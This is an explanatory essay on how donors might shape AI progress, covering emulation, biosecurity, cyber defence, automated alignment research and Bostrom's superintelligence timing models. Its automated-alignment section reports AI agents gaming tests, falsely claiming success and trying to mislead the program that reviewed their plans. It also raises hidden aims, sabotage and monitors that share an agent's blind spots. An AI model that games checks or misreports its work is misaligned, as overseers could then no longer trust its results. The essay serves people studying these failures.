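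Bostrom's case for promoting emulation is stronger for someone who doubts that humans can solve the control problem themselves, or who expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time. Emulation now looks likely to arrive later. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, fewer than 500 people worldwide work on brain emulation, far fewer than work on AI. A donor could therefore speed the field up noticeably, but would be unlikely to make emulation arrive before AI without a long pause in AI development.

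One recent critic argues that emulation research does harm until it completely succeeds, because any project that gets close will have produced powerful partial copies that AI developers can use. Filling gaps in the data with machine learning makes this worse, since the result may become more capable without becoming more human. A researcher who mostly agrees makes an exception for mapping the brain's wiring. He thinks that studying the parts of the brain that produce innate drives such as compassion could show us how to give AI good motives, and that these parts are largely separate from the parts that learn. This seems the right kind of exception to look for, because it depends on what a project would reveal, whether or not anyone finishes an emulation.

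### When a treatment and a weapon need the same knowledge

When a donor funds AI for medicine, the benefit and the danger may be linked more closely than this, even if the funding doesn't speed up AI in general. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) discusses Evo 2, a model that the Arc Institute trained on about 128,000 genomes. As a precaution, the developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, so the model is very bad at designing viruses that infect humans.

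Nielsen thinks others could almost certainly undo this cheaply by training the model further, since the institute released it openly. They would also have good commercial reasons to do so, because gene therapies often use modified viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells, and these viruses have to get past the immune system. A donor hoping for gene therapies against ageing would therefore want the ability that the developers tried to leave out.

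He concludes that "a deep enough understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use", meaning people can use it for good or harm. He presents this as a rule of thumb, and it doesn't tell a donor how closely a given benefit is linked to a given danger. A model that predicts which patients will benefit from an existing drug seems far safer than one that designs viruses, even though both are AI for medicine.

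### Speeding up the good or slowing down the bad

One response to these leaks is to slow dangerous AI directly. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think this is worth doing but usually less promising than speeding up beneficial uses. A donor can pay for a better forecasting tool and few people will object, but stopping a profitable technology requires persuading every capable developer, since another company can do whatever one company gives up.

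The freedom to act alone also creates a risk, because Sandberg's point that a good project needs only one funder to say yes applies equally to a bad one. Suppose ten donors consider a dataset that is too dangerous to publish, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe. The chance that at least one of them funds it is 65 per cent. Donors can reduce this risk by consulting one another before funding anything that might be dangerous, but they then lose some of the speed that makes acting alone attractive.

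Proposals to slow AI have become more ambitious. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has discussed options including limiting the production of advanced chips, writing technical controls into treaties, and deciding as a society not to build machines smarter than humans. He thinks society can't currently choose to stop but should be able to.

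A single donor can't impose any of this, but can help make it possible. Countries that would all like an agreement may still refuse it because none trusts the others to keep it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore list AI tools for checking compliance with treaties among the uses worth speeding up. They also warn that tools for coordination could help a small group seize power, or commit people to choices before they are wise enough to make them.

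A donor could also support kinds of AI that are easier to inspect. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give the example of favoring agents built with software around a language model, because people can read their steps, over agents trained as a single system. Early support might have lasting effects, because later developers build on what already exists. But improving a whole approach to AI may speed up general progress more than improving one use of it, and the donor would be competing with companies that have far more money.

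### Who decides what is dangerous?

All these choices require judging which technologies are dangerous. Thoughtful people who found this obvious often gave Nielsen opposite answers. Some told him that brain-computer interfaces were clearly protective because they might help humans keep up with AI, while others thought they were clearly dangerous because companies or governments might use them to control people. The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack threatens enormous destruction but may deter the first attack. A vaccine can also help an aggressor who withholds it from the other side.

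The effect often depends on who controls the technology, which can be hard to foresee when funding the research. Bostrom's 2002 article listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, whereas Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Nielsen also thinks the principle favours people who are comfortable with technology, because it assumes the cure for technology is more technology. Many others have little say in what gets built.

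Even when people agree about a danger, commercial pressure may decide the outcome. Markets supply safety well when a failure quickly and visibly hurts customers. After several crashes of the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, rival manufacturers learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the harm takes decades or falls on third parties, as with asbestos or air pollution. This distinction is useful to a donor because a company will probably pay to stop its chatbot insulting customers, but has much less reason to pay for protection against a pandemic that a stranger starts with another company's model. Nielsen suggests taxing risky technologies or setting up an investment fund for protective ones, but only as starting points.

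Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a different emphasis in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). His "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, means speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack while avoiding those that concentrate power. Typical examples are cleaner indoor air and more secure software, though AI can also help attackers find flaws in software. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt regard their own programme as a version of d/acc that is limited to AI and more focused on extreme risks.

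Defensive acceleration partly answers the question of who decides, because many people can build defences without an authority ranking every technology. Nielsen makes a related point about fire, which we manage with better building materials, alarms and inspections rather than by trying to make matches safe. As of 2014, the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. But it is still hard to foresee a technology's effects, as the dispute over Reagan's missile shield showed.

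Defences may also come too slowly if AI advances very fast. In a January 2025 follow-up, Buterin argued for making people legally liable for harm done with AI. If that proved too weak, he wanted the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical time. Unlike building defences, such a cut would need general agreement.

### AI companies founded in the name of safety

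People argue about these issues most in the cases of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to develop AI for everyone's benefit, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 with an emphasis on safety. Both later built some of the most capable models in the world. Their founders combined two indirect routes, since they hoped to steer AI by helping to build it.

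The companies' main argument is that nobody can learn to make advanced AI safe without advanced AI to study. Nielsen accepts this for the problem of keeping an AI system under control. Another argument is that the benefits are too large to give up. Clark writes that one can imagine plausible ways for AI to kill everyone, but he considers building it one of the best ways for our species to advance.

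Founders can also argue that somebody else would build it anyway. Bostrom examined this reasoning in a footnote that appears in *Differential technological development*. He imagines a technology that gives its inventors a small benefit and imposes a larger harm on everyone. Even a largely altruistic inventor might build it, reasoning that the harm will happen regardless and they may as well have the benefit. This reasoning holds only if joining in doesn't affect the harm. When the harm is a thousand times the benefit, joining in is a mistake if it raises the probability of the harm by more than 0.1 percentage points.

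Critics say that these companies did make a difference, by intensifying the competition. The clearest evidence is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which Google followed with a public chatbot within four months. Google already had the underlying technology, so ChatGPT probably affected when Google released a product more than what it was able to build. Anthropic says it had trained a chatbot earlier in 2022 and chose not to release it. It released one in March 2023, once the race had begun. This suggests that a cautious company can hold back for a while, but may stop doing so when rivals release their products.

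Nielsen, who attended OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015 but declined any further involvement, makes a broader charge that applies to safety research itself. He believes nearly all the work that leading companies do to control their models also serves their business. One such method, training a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly, made chatbots much more useful to customers and so helped AI to spread. Christiano, who helped to develop the method, defended it in 2023, arguing that researchers could hardly tackle more difficult alignment problems before solving the basic ones. Nielsen calls the defence thoughtful but unconvincing.

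Nielsen's point also weakens part of the charge. If customers would have demanded such methods anyway, the safety-minded researchers sped up commercial AI less than it seems, but they also deserve less credit for making it safer. More recently, Amodei estimated that coding models already make Anthropic's own work somewhat faster. Anthropic sells such models, so they can speed up its rivals' work too.

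None of this shows how AI would have developed without the two companies. Google and others might have moved more slowly, or reached the same point a little later with less safety research. A donor can avoid part of this uncertainty by leaving companies to fund the safety work their customers already want. A grant is more likely to add something if it pays for work with little commercial value, such as independent tests of whether a model is hiding dangerous abilities.

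## Causes that reduce catastrophic risk

The indirect route fits best where AI is part of the danger. Malaria doesn't get worse when AI improves, so a donor who fights malaria and ignores AI only misses an opportunity. A donor worried about uncontrollable AI, mass hacking or engineered viruses can't ignore AI, because better AI may bring these dangers closer whatever the donor does. Most of the value in these causes comes from the order in which protections and dangers arrive, so the donor needs to know which is ahead.

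### Automating AI safety research

AI may soon improve AI faster than people can make the results safe. The proposed protection is to have AI do safety research just as fast. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the first, more capable AI speeds up work on AI capability. In the second, which he calls "AI for AI safety", people safely use capable AI to get better at handling the next generation. He expects disaster if the first loop runs fast while safety research still depends on slow, scarce human labor, unless the safety problem turns out to be small or developers hold back.

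Carlsmith's immediate goal is AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building it can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence, because anyone who could do the second could do the first. Even if humans can't work out how to make superintelligence safe by themselves, they might be able to build this AI and solve the rest with its help. They could also keep checking its work, so automating the research doesn't have to mean handing over control.

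The main objection is that people would have to trust the systems doing the research. Carlsmith thinks that trust depends on how people can check the research. Much research on AI capability aims to raise a number, which anyone can check. Experimental safety research resembles ordinary science, which people have learned to judge fairly well. But some safety questions are closer to philosophy, where people can do little except think about the answer and have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. Carlsmith would automate the experimental work first, then use it to develop better ways of checking the rest. He also warns that an AI with hidden aims might sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas.

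AIs that do research could mislead people even if they are honest. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute point out that nobody can safely release a powerful model to see whether it does harm, so researchers have to infer its behaviour from indirect tests. If training rewards an AI for work that human reviewers approve of, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Current models already make some errors of this general kind. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29 per cent of the time.

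Another problem is that combining many results can lead to a badly wrong conclusion even if no individual paper contains a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a new model has no hidden aims, but all rely on the same assumption about how models behave. Suppose researchers start out thinking that hidden aims are as likely as not. Each paper was certain to be reassuring if the model had no hidden aims, and had a 50 per cent chance of being reassuring if it did. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the probability of hidden aims to about 0.1 per cent. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared assumption is false, and the papers would then have been reassuring either way, the probability is about 9 per cent.

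In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents on the part of safety research that is easiest to measure. They chose ten known faults in language models, including deception, inventing facts, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to correct a small open model. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents could see and build on one another's work and scores.

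A separate program scored each method on three to five tests. For each test, it measured how far the method had moved the model from its original score towards a perfect one. It then combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method got no credit unless it improved the model's score on every test. The program rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents never saw the test questions, and the rules forbade them to copy answers from a stronger model.

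For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved the score on an extra test the agents didn't know about. The selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times the original size, and nearly always helped when another AI probed the model in conversation. But the faults didn't disappear, and in two comparisons on sycophancy the full system closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each proposal. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the AI, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the AI's score was the best of about 150 attempts and so partly reflected luck. Researchers at the leading companies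 might also have done better. Still, the AI was much cheaper. At the study's rate of $4 an hour per agent, five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, not counting the chips for training, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time.

Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit covering the ten faults, against 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training. Two of the three authors were working with Anthropic, so an independent replication would be valuable.

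The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in some they tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of the winning methods came from an attempt that the researchers identified as cheating. However, Claude Opus 4.8 also did the monitoring, and a monitor may share the blind spots of the agent it monitors.

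Safety research no longer has to move at human speed when a good test exists. Capability research probably remains ahead, because it has more such tests. Nobody can write a test for a fault that nobody has noticed, and some faults may appear only after an AI has worked for days, which makes experiments on them slow. Chen and colleagues worry that this will make safety improve more slowly than capability.

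A donor could help by paying for tests. When the agents had only one test to aim at, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests, so several independent tests for a neglected fault may be more useful than another proposed fix. The donor could also fund the kind of experiment Bowkis and colleagues suggest, in which one team hides errors in a collection of research and another tries to find them. That would measure how far people can trust automated research, before they have to rely on it.

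### Giving defenders better AI first

In cyber security, the same ability often serves both attack and defence. An AI that finds a flaw in a program can help its owner fix it or help a criminal break in. Speeding up this ability for everyone doesn't make flaws more likely to be fixed before they are exploited, but giving it to defenders first might. This policy is called differential access.

*Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes three levels of access. Developers would promote low-risk tools widely, manage who gets riskier ones, and restrict the most dangerous to selected defenders. Some defenders would get access even at the strictest level, because the tools can't protect anyone unless they are used.

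Anthropic adopted a strict version in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered the model to a group of defenders that included a dozen large technology companies, such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations. OpenAI preferred wider access with graduated safeguards. According to an article in Lawfare, it expanded a programme that gives qualifying defenders different levels of access to GPT-5.4-Cyber. A wider programme reaches more of the organisations that need help, but it also has more users who might misuse the model or let somebody else do so.

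Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, states that the company and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Using Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. Mythos Preview also helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

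Progress was slower for open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects and reported these figures for flaws it rated high or critical:

| Stage by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws the model rated as serious | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by security experts | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
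| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

The last two rows include some flaws that Anthropic reported without an expert check, because maintainers had asked to receive them directly. Other maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Fixing a serious flaw takes two weeks on average, and many volunteers were already struggling with large numbers of poor AI-written reports.

Anthropic expected many more fixes to follow, since maintainers customarily have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, has been counting them. In September, his *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) compared 26,153 findings with 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, still under 2 per cent of the findings. By November the totals were 37,966 findings and 217 fixes,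 according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). That is about one new fix for every 800 new findings since September.

These percentages probably make the programme look worse than it is, because the ledger seems incomplete and many findings may not need urgent attention. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude considered 91.5 per cent serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. But if many findings are unimportant, the totals also overstate what the model achieved.

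In October, The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported a much larger total for Project Glasswing, at least 129,000 verified flaws, and said that more security teams can now use models with reduced safeguards. The total apparently includes work beyond the open-source scan that VulnCheck follows. Outsiders can't easily check how many of these flaws the programme's partners have fixed. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objects to this secrecy and disputes the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

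For Firefox, protection seems to have come first, because Mozilla controls the code and can send a new version to its users. For organisations that rely on old or volunteer-run software, attackers may be ahead. IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) quotes the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, which expects attackers to gain more at first because defenders' routines for installing fixes weren't designed for so many flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that the need for skilled labour used to limit the number of attacks, and AI could remove that limit. However, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways AI might affect cyber conflict and finds no single answer about which side it favours.

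So far there is little sign that attackers are exploiting the flaws Anthropic reported. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and identified only two that attackers had used. But keeping flaws secret offers limited protection, because criminals could find them independently. Maintainers had fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that other people were finding the same ones.

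The value of a head start depends on how quickly defenders use it. Suppose a hospital installs updates once a year, at a random time. If a fix appears six months before attackers get an equally good model, the hospital has a 50 per cent chance of installing it in time. A hospital that updates every month would certainly do so. Anthropic expected other companies to build comparable models soon, and its own models keep improving. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* on a November release that Anthropic says is better at finding flaws. Defenders will probably need a new head start with each generation of models.

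Donors can pay for fixing software flaws and installing the updates, though they can't grant early access to Anthropic's models. Companies using the generally available Claude Opus 4.7 fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, because they were repairing their own code, while open-source projects with help from a stronger model fixed far fewer. This suggests that money for maintainers, or for engineers who help hospitals install updates, would now do more than a better tool for finding flaws. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* also notes that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seem less involved in the company programmes, so those are reasonable places to start.

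### Pandemics: better detection or cleaner air?

AI could make an engineered pandemic more likely by teaching laboratory skills to novices, or by helping experts design a pathogen worse than any nature has produced. The best evidence on the first possibility is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Using a harmless virus, the participants attempted tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could search the internet, and half could also use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters.

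Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference well within what chance would produce. AI seemed to help more with growing cells, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded compared with 55 per cent of the other group, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made no difference or reduced success.

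The trial doesn't show that AI is harmless. Its planners had expected success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Since so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models were also from mid-2025, and newer ones may be better at teaching. On the other hand, the organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

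The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful source. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may know too little to notice such mistakes, while experts can catch them, which might explain why AI has looked more helpful in studies with trained scientists. If they are right, AI should help protection more than attack for now, since most people with the relevant training presumably don't want to cause a pandemic. But one capable attacker may be enough to cause a disaster, so protection has to work nearly everywhere.

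Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest two main uses of AI to protect against pandemics. Screening systems could check orders for synthetic DNA and stop people from making dangerous viruses. Surveillance systems could detect an outbreak early enough to contain it, and contact-tracing apps could give people advice based on their own movements and exposure. They present these as promising ideas and don't report how well any existing system works, so it is too early to claim that AI has put pandemic protection ahead of the danger.

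Early detection can be very valuable when a disease spreads fast. If cases double every three days, an alarm that comes a week sooner lets the response begin with about a fifth as many cases. But an alarm achieves much less if hospitals have no masks to hand out and the government spends the extra week deciding what to do.

Stockpiling protective equipment and cleaning indoor air don't require AI. They also don't require anyone to identify the disease first, because a good filter removes airborne particles whether they carry influenza or something new. Suppose each infected person would infect three others. Cleaner air that prevents 40 per cent of those infections reduces the number to 1.8, and masks that prevent half of the remainder reduce it to 0.9. Together the two measures shrink the outbreak without a vaccine or a drug, though it would still grow with either one alone. These percentages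 are illustrative, and the actual effects vary with buildings and people's habits.

Screening can stop an outbreak from starting, but only if suppliers use it, and a buyer turned away by one company may go to another. It also has to keep up as AI gets better at designing biological sequences. Air filters and masks mostly avoid this problem, but they don't protect against diseases that don't spread through the air.

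The direct measures look like the safer choice for the donor. They also protect against natural pandemics, and they will still be useful if AI develops more slowly than people expect. Their main obstacles are money, installation and building rules, so waiting for better AI would gain little. AI detection is a sensible addition where a health agency already has the equipment and authority to act on an alarm. Persuading more suppliers to take part in screening may help more than improving the screening software, at least until coverage is nearly complete.

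### Forecasting, negotiation and philosophy

AI could also change the world faster than governments can understand it or agree on what to do. AI that helps people make better judgements and reach agreement could reduce this risk. Better decisions would also help with all the dangers above, but it is harder to get evidence that this kind of AI works than evidence that safety research works.

Forecasting is the easiest of these abilities to measure, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens. The laboratory trial illustrates how much forecasts could improve. Before the results came in, subject experts and superforecasters predicted that 12 per cent of the novices taking part would succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. Because the numbers were small, the trial is weak evidence about the true effect of AI, but it does show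 that experienced people can be badly wrong on the kind of question that determines how tightly companies restrict a model.

An AI that predicted such results better would be useful, and a donor could test one on studies that haven't yet reported. Chen and colleagues propose a more specialised AI that would predict whether a safety method will work before anyone spends days testing it. Their 1,601 attempts, each with a description and usually a score, are the kind of data that could train it. Bowkis and colleagues would also test AI on groups of related events, to see whether it allows for several forecasts failing for the same reason. A good record on questions like these wouldn't prove that an AI can predict a catastrophe decades ahead, because the AI would have had no similar cases to learn from.

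Negotiation tools might help when an agreement has many parties and little time. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that AI could search many possible deals and find ones that every side prefers to the present situation. It might also process secret information without revealing it. For example, two countries could let an AI inspect their data centres and tell each side only whether the other was keeping to an agreed limit. Both would need to trust the inspector, so the difficult part may be proving that neither side had tampered with it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt present no measured results for such tools. Also, a deal that both sides accept isn't necessarily good for people who took no part in the negotiation.

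Philosophy is even harder to check, and is one of Carlsmith's main examples of a field in which people have no strong test of who is right. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope that AI could help people avoid serious moral errors, and worry that a superintelligent AI with poor philosophical foundations could go badly wrong. But an AI that learns from human approval may become better at persuading people without becoming better at ethics. A tool that looks for objections and hidden assumptions in an argument seems easier to trust than a system built to identify the correct moral theory, because readers could judge the tool's findings for themselves.

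All these tools could also help a small group gain power and keep it. If one company or government could predict its opponents' decisions and negotiate better than anyone else, it might win most disputes while appearing to follow the rules. It may therefore be sensible to make the best forecasting and negotiation tools widely available, because restricting them to a few organisations creates this imbalance. Cyber security differs because restricting a flaw-finding model to a few trusted organisations can protect everyone who uses their software. A donor could reduce the risk of concentrated power by funding public tools, or by helping parliaments and other oversight bodies use AI as skilfully as the people they oversee.

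Wide access doesn't solve every problem. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt are especially worried about tools that let people make binding commitments. These tools might let two rivals promise not to race each other, but they might also let someone make credible threats of harm. If everyone had them, groups might rush to make their threats first.

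## Disease and ageing

The main reason for speed in medicine is that people die while they wait for treatments. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, mostly from ageing and disease. If treatments that could save a third of them came a year earlier, about 20 million people would live longer. Harm from delay matters more here than for any other cause in this report, so speeding up AI in general could help more here.

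Planned Obsolescence's *The costs of caution* applies this reasoning to cancer, arguing that anyone who thinks people might cure it by 2200 should also expect that AI could bring the cure much sooner. Some readers replied that society already gives up possible treatments to avoid danger, for instance when it restricts experiments that make viruses more infectious. Others thought that curing cancer didn't require general AI, which is a case for speeding up one use of AI rather than AI in general.

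### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the most detailed argument for accepting danger in order to get superintelligence sooner. He responds to the slogan that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by pointing out that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. He compares developing AI to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette.

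In his simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never launch it. If they never do, the average person alive today has 40 years left. If they launch it and it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 per cent, the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, so people live another 1,400 years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if the chance of success multiplied by 1,400 is more than 40, which holds when the risk of universal death is below about 97 per cent.

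The general condition for launching is

**risk < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)**

where

- *m*₀ is a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence (1/40 in the example);
- *m*₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1,400);
- *q*₀ is the quality of a year of life without superintelligence;
- *q*₁ is the quality of a year after a successful launch.

Someone with a constant yearly risk of death *m* lives for 1/*m* years on average, so the condition compares *q*₀/*m*₀ with the chance of success times *q*₁/*m*₁. If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6 per cent. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives and doesn't make life better, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

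Bostrom told a reader that he didn't mean this model to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. The model leaves out the option of waiting until superintelligence is safer, which is often better than launching now or never launching.

### How long to wait

His second model includes that option. Safety research reduces the risk by a constant fraction each year, while people continue to die at the old rate. If *p*₀ is the risk of launching today and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls, life expectancy is highest when

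**wait = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]**

If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* equals −ln(1 − *g*). A negative answer means that people should launch immediately.

These are some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The figures in brackets apply to people who value each year of life 3 per cent less than the year before it.

| Yearly fall in risk | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
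|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none (none) | none (29 years) | 14 years (76 years) |
| 10% | 8 months (2.6 years) | 9.4 years (11.3 years) | 13.8 years (15.8 years) |
| 50% | 2.6 years (2.6 years) | 3.9 years (3.9 years) | 4.6 years (4.6 years) |
| 90% | 1.3 years (1.3 years) | 1.7 years (1.7 years) | 1.9 years (1.9 years) |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. In the column for a 50 per cent risk, if the risk falls by 1 per cent a year, waiting a year lowers it by only half a percentage point. A person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year, and half of those who die would have survived the launch, so these deaths lower the chance of survival by about 1.2 points, which is more than the wait gains. If the risk falls by 90 per cent a year, it drops to 5 per cent after one year and about 1 per cent after 1.7 years, so waiting longer gains little. The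 longest waits are worthwhile at rates in between. At 10 per cent a year, it is worth waiting 9.4 years, by which time the risk is still 19 per cent.

Discounting usually makes people more willing to wait, because most of the benefit of a successful launch is centuries away. Discounting matters most when safety progress is slow. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the formula for launching now or never gives a limit of only 44 per cent, so the figure of 97 per cent depends on caring about the year 3000 as much as about next year. However, if life after the launch would be far better than life now, discounting can favour an earlier launch, since impatient people want the better life to start soon.

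The model probably overstates how many people would die because of a short delay. With a constant 2.5 per cent annual risk of death, about 200 million of the 8 billion people now alive would die in the first year. The actual number is 62 million, because most people are fairly young and their risk of death rises later. A delay of a year or two would therefore lead to about a third as many deaths as the model implies.

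The best launch date also differs between people. Suppose again that the risk is 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. Someone who expects to live 10 more years would do best to wait about four months, while someone who expects 60 would do best to wait nearly 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait.

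He also considers a model in which safety research speeds up once developers have a system ready to launch, because they can study the system itself. In most versions, the best plan includes a pause of months or a few years between building the system and releasing it widely. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But he warns that a badly designed pause could move development to military projects or less careful countries, or become permanent.

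For a donor who wants to cure ageing, this is a qualified argument for speeding up AI in general. It supports moving quickly until the system exists and cautiously after that, when the donor can help by paying for tests that help developers decide whether to launch.

### Only people alive today

All these results are based on the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now, or will exist whatever we choose. If everyone dies, the model counts the years of life that 8 billion people lose, but not the lives of the generations who would have followed.

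On Beckstead's figures, the gift discussed earlier, which brings AI forward by five minutes, raises the risk of extinction by about 1 in 80 million, an expected loss of 100 lives. About 600 people die in the world every five minutes, so if AI would prevent more than a sixth of those deaths, the gift saves more lives than it is expected to lose. The expected loss is larger than the number saved if extinction would mean losing about 50 billion lives or more, because the additional lives increase the loss without increasing the benefit of speed.

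Counting future generations also changes the best waiting time. Someone concerned only with humanity's survival would wait for as long as safety research reduces the risk from AI by more each year than other dangers add. Beckstead's survey figures put these at about 0.16 percentage points a year. If the risk from AI starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is about 33 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch is 1.5 per cent instead of 19. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) reached a similar conclusion with an earlier model. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that people who cared mainly about their own survival would accept a higher one.

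In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who writes about AI risk, attacks Bostrom's decision to analyse this view at all. He counts Bostrom among his greatest influences, and Bostrom's paper shocked him because Bostrom's earlier work had stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. In Häggström's view, Bostrom can encourage people to hurry, then say that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

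When readers made similar complaints online, Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct on its own. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible ethics, and that the parts are easier to study separately. He had spent much of his career on the impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live. He thought governments were even further from following that view, since they spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. One reader answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any.

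The reader seems right about that, and even a modest concern for the future changes the result. Another reader supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. In the example with a 9.4-year wait, they could then wait nearly 20 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 to about 6 per cent.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. He thinks the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their families, but he expects its effects roughly to cancel out, since a grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake while they might want an earlier one for hers. This argument doesn't cover people who want humanity to continue after everyone they know has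 died.

Consent seems to be the hardest objection to answer. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk, and he points out that Bostrom never mentions consent. A surgeon who thinks an operation is worth the risk still has to ask the patient. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy, but a reader who remembers the comparison with surgery could easily forget this.

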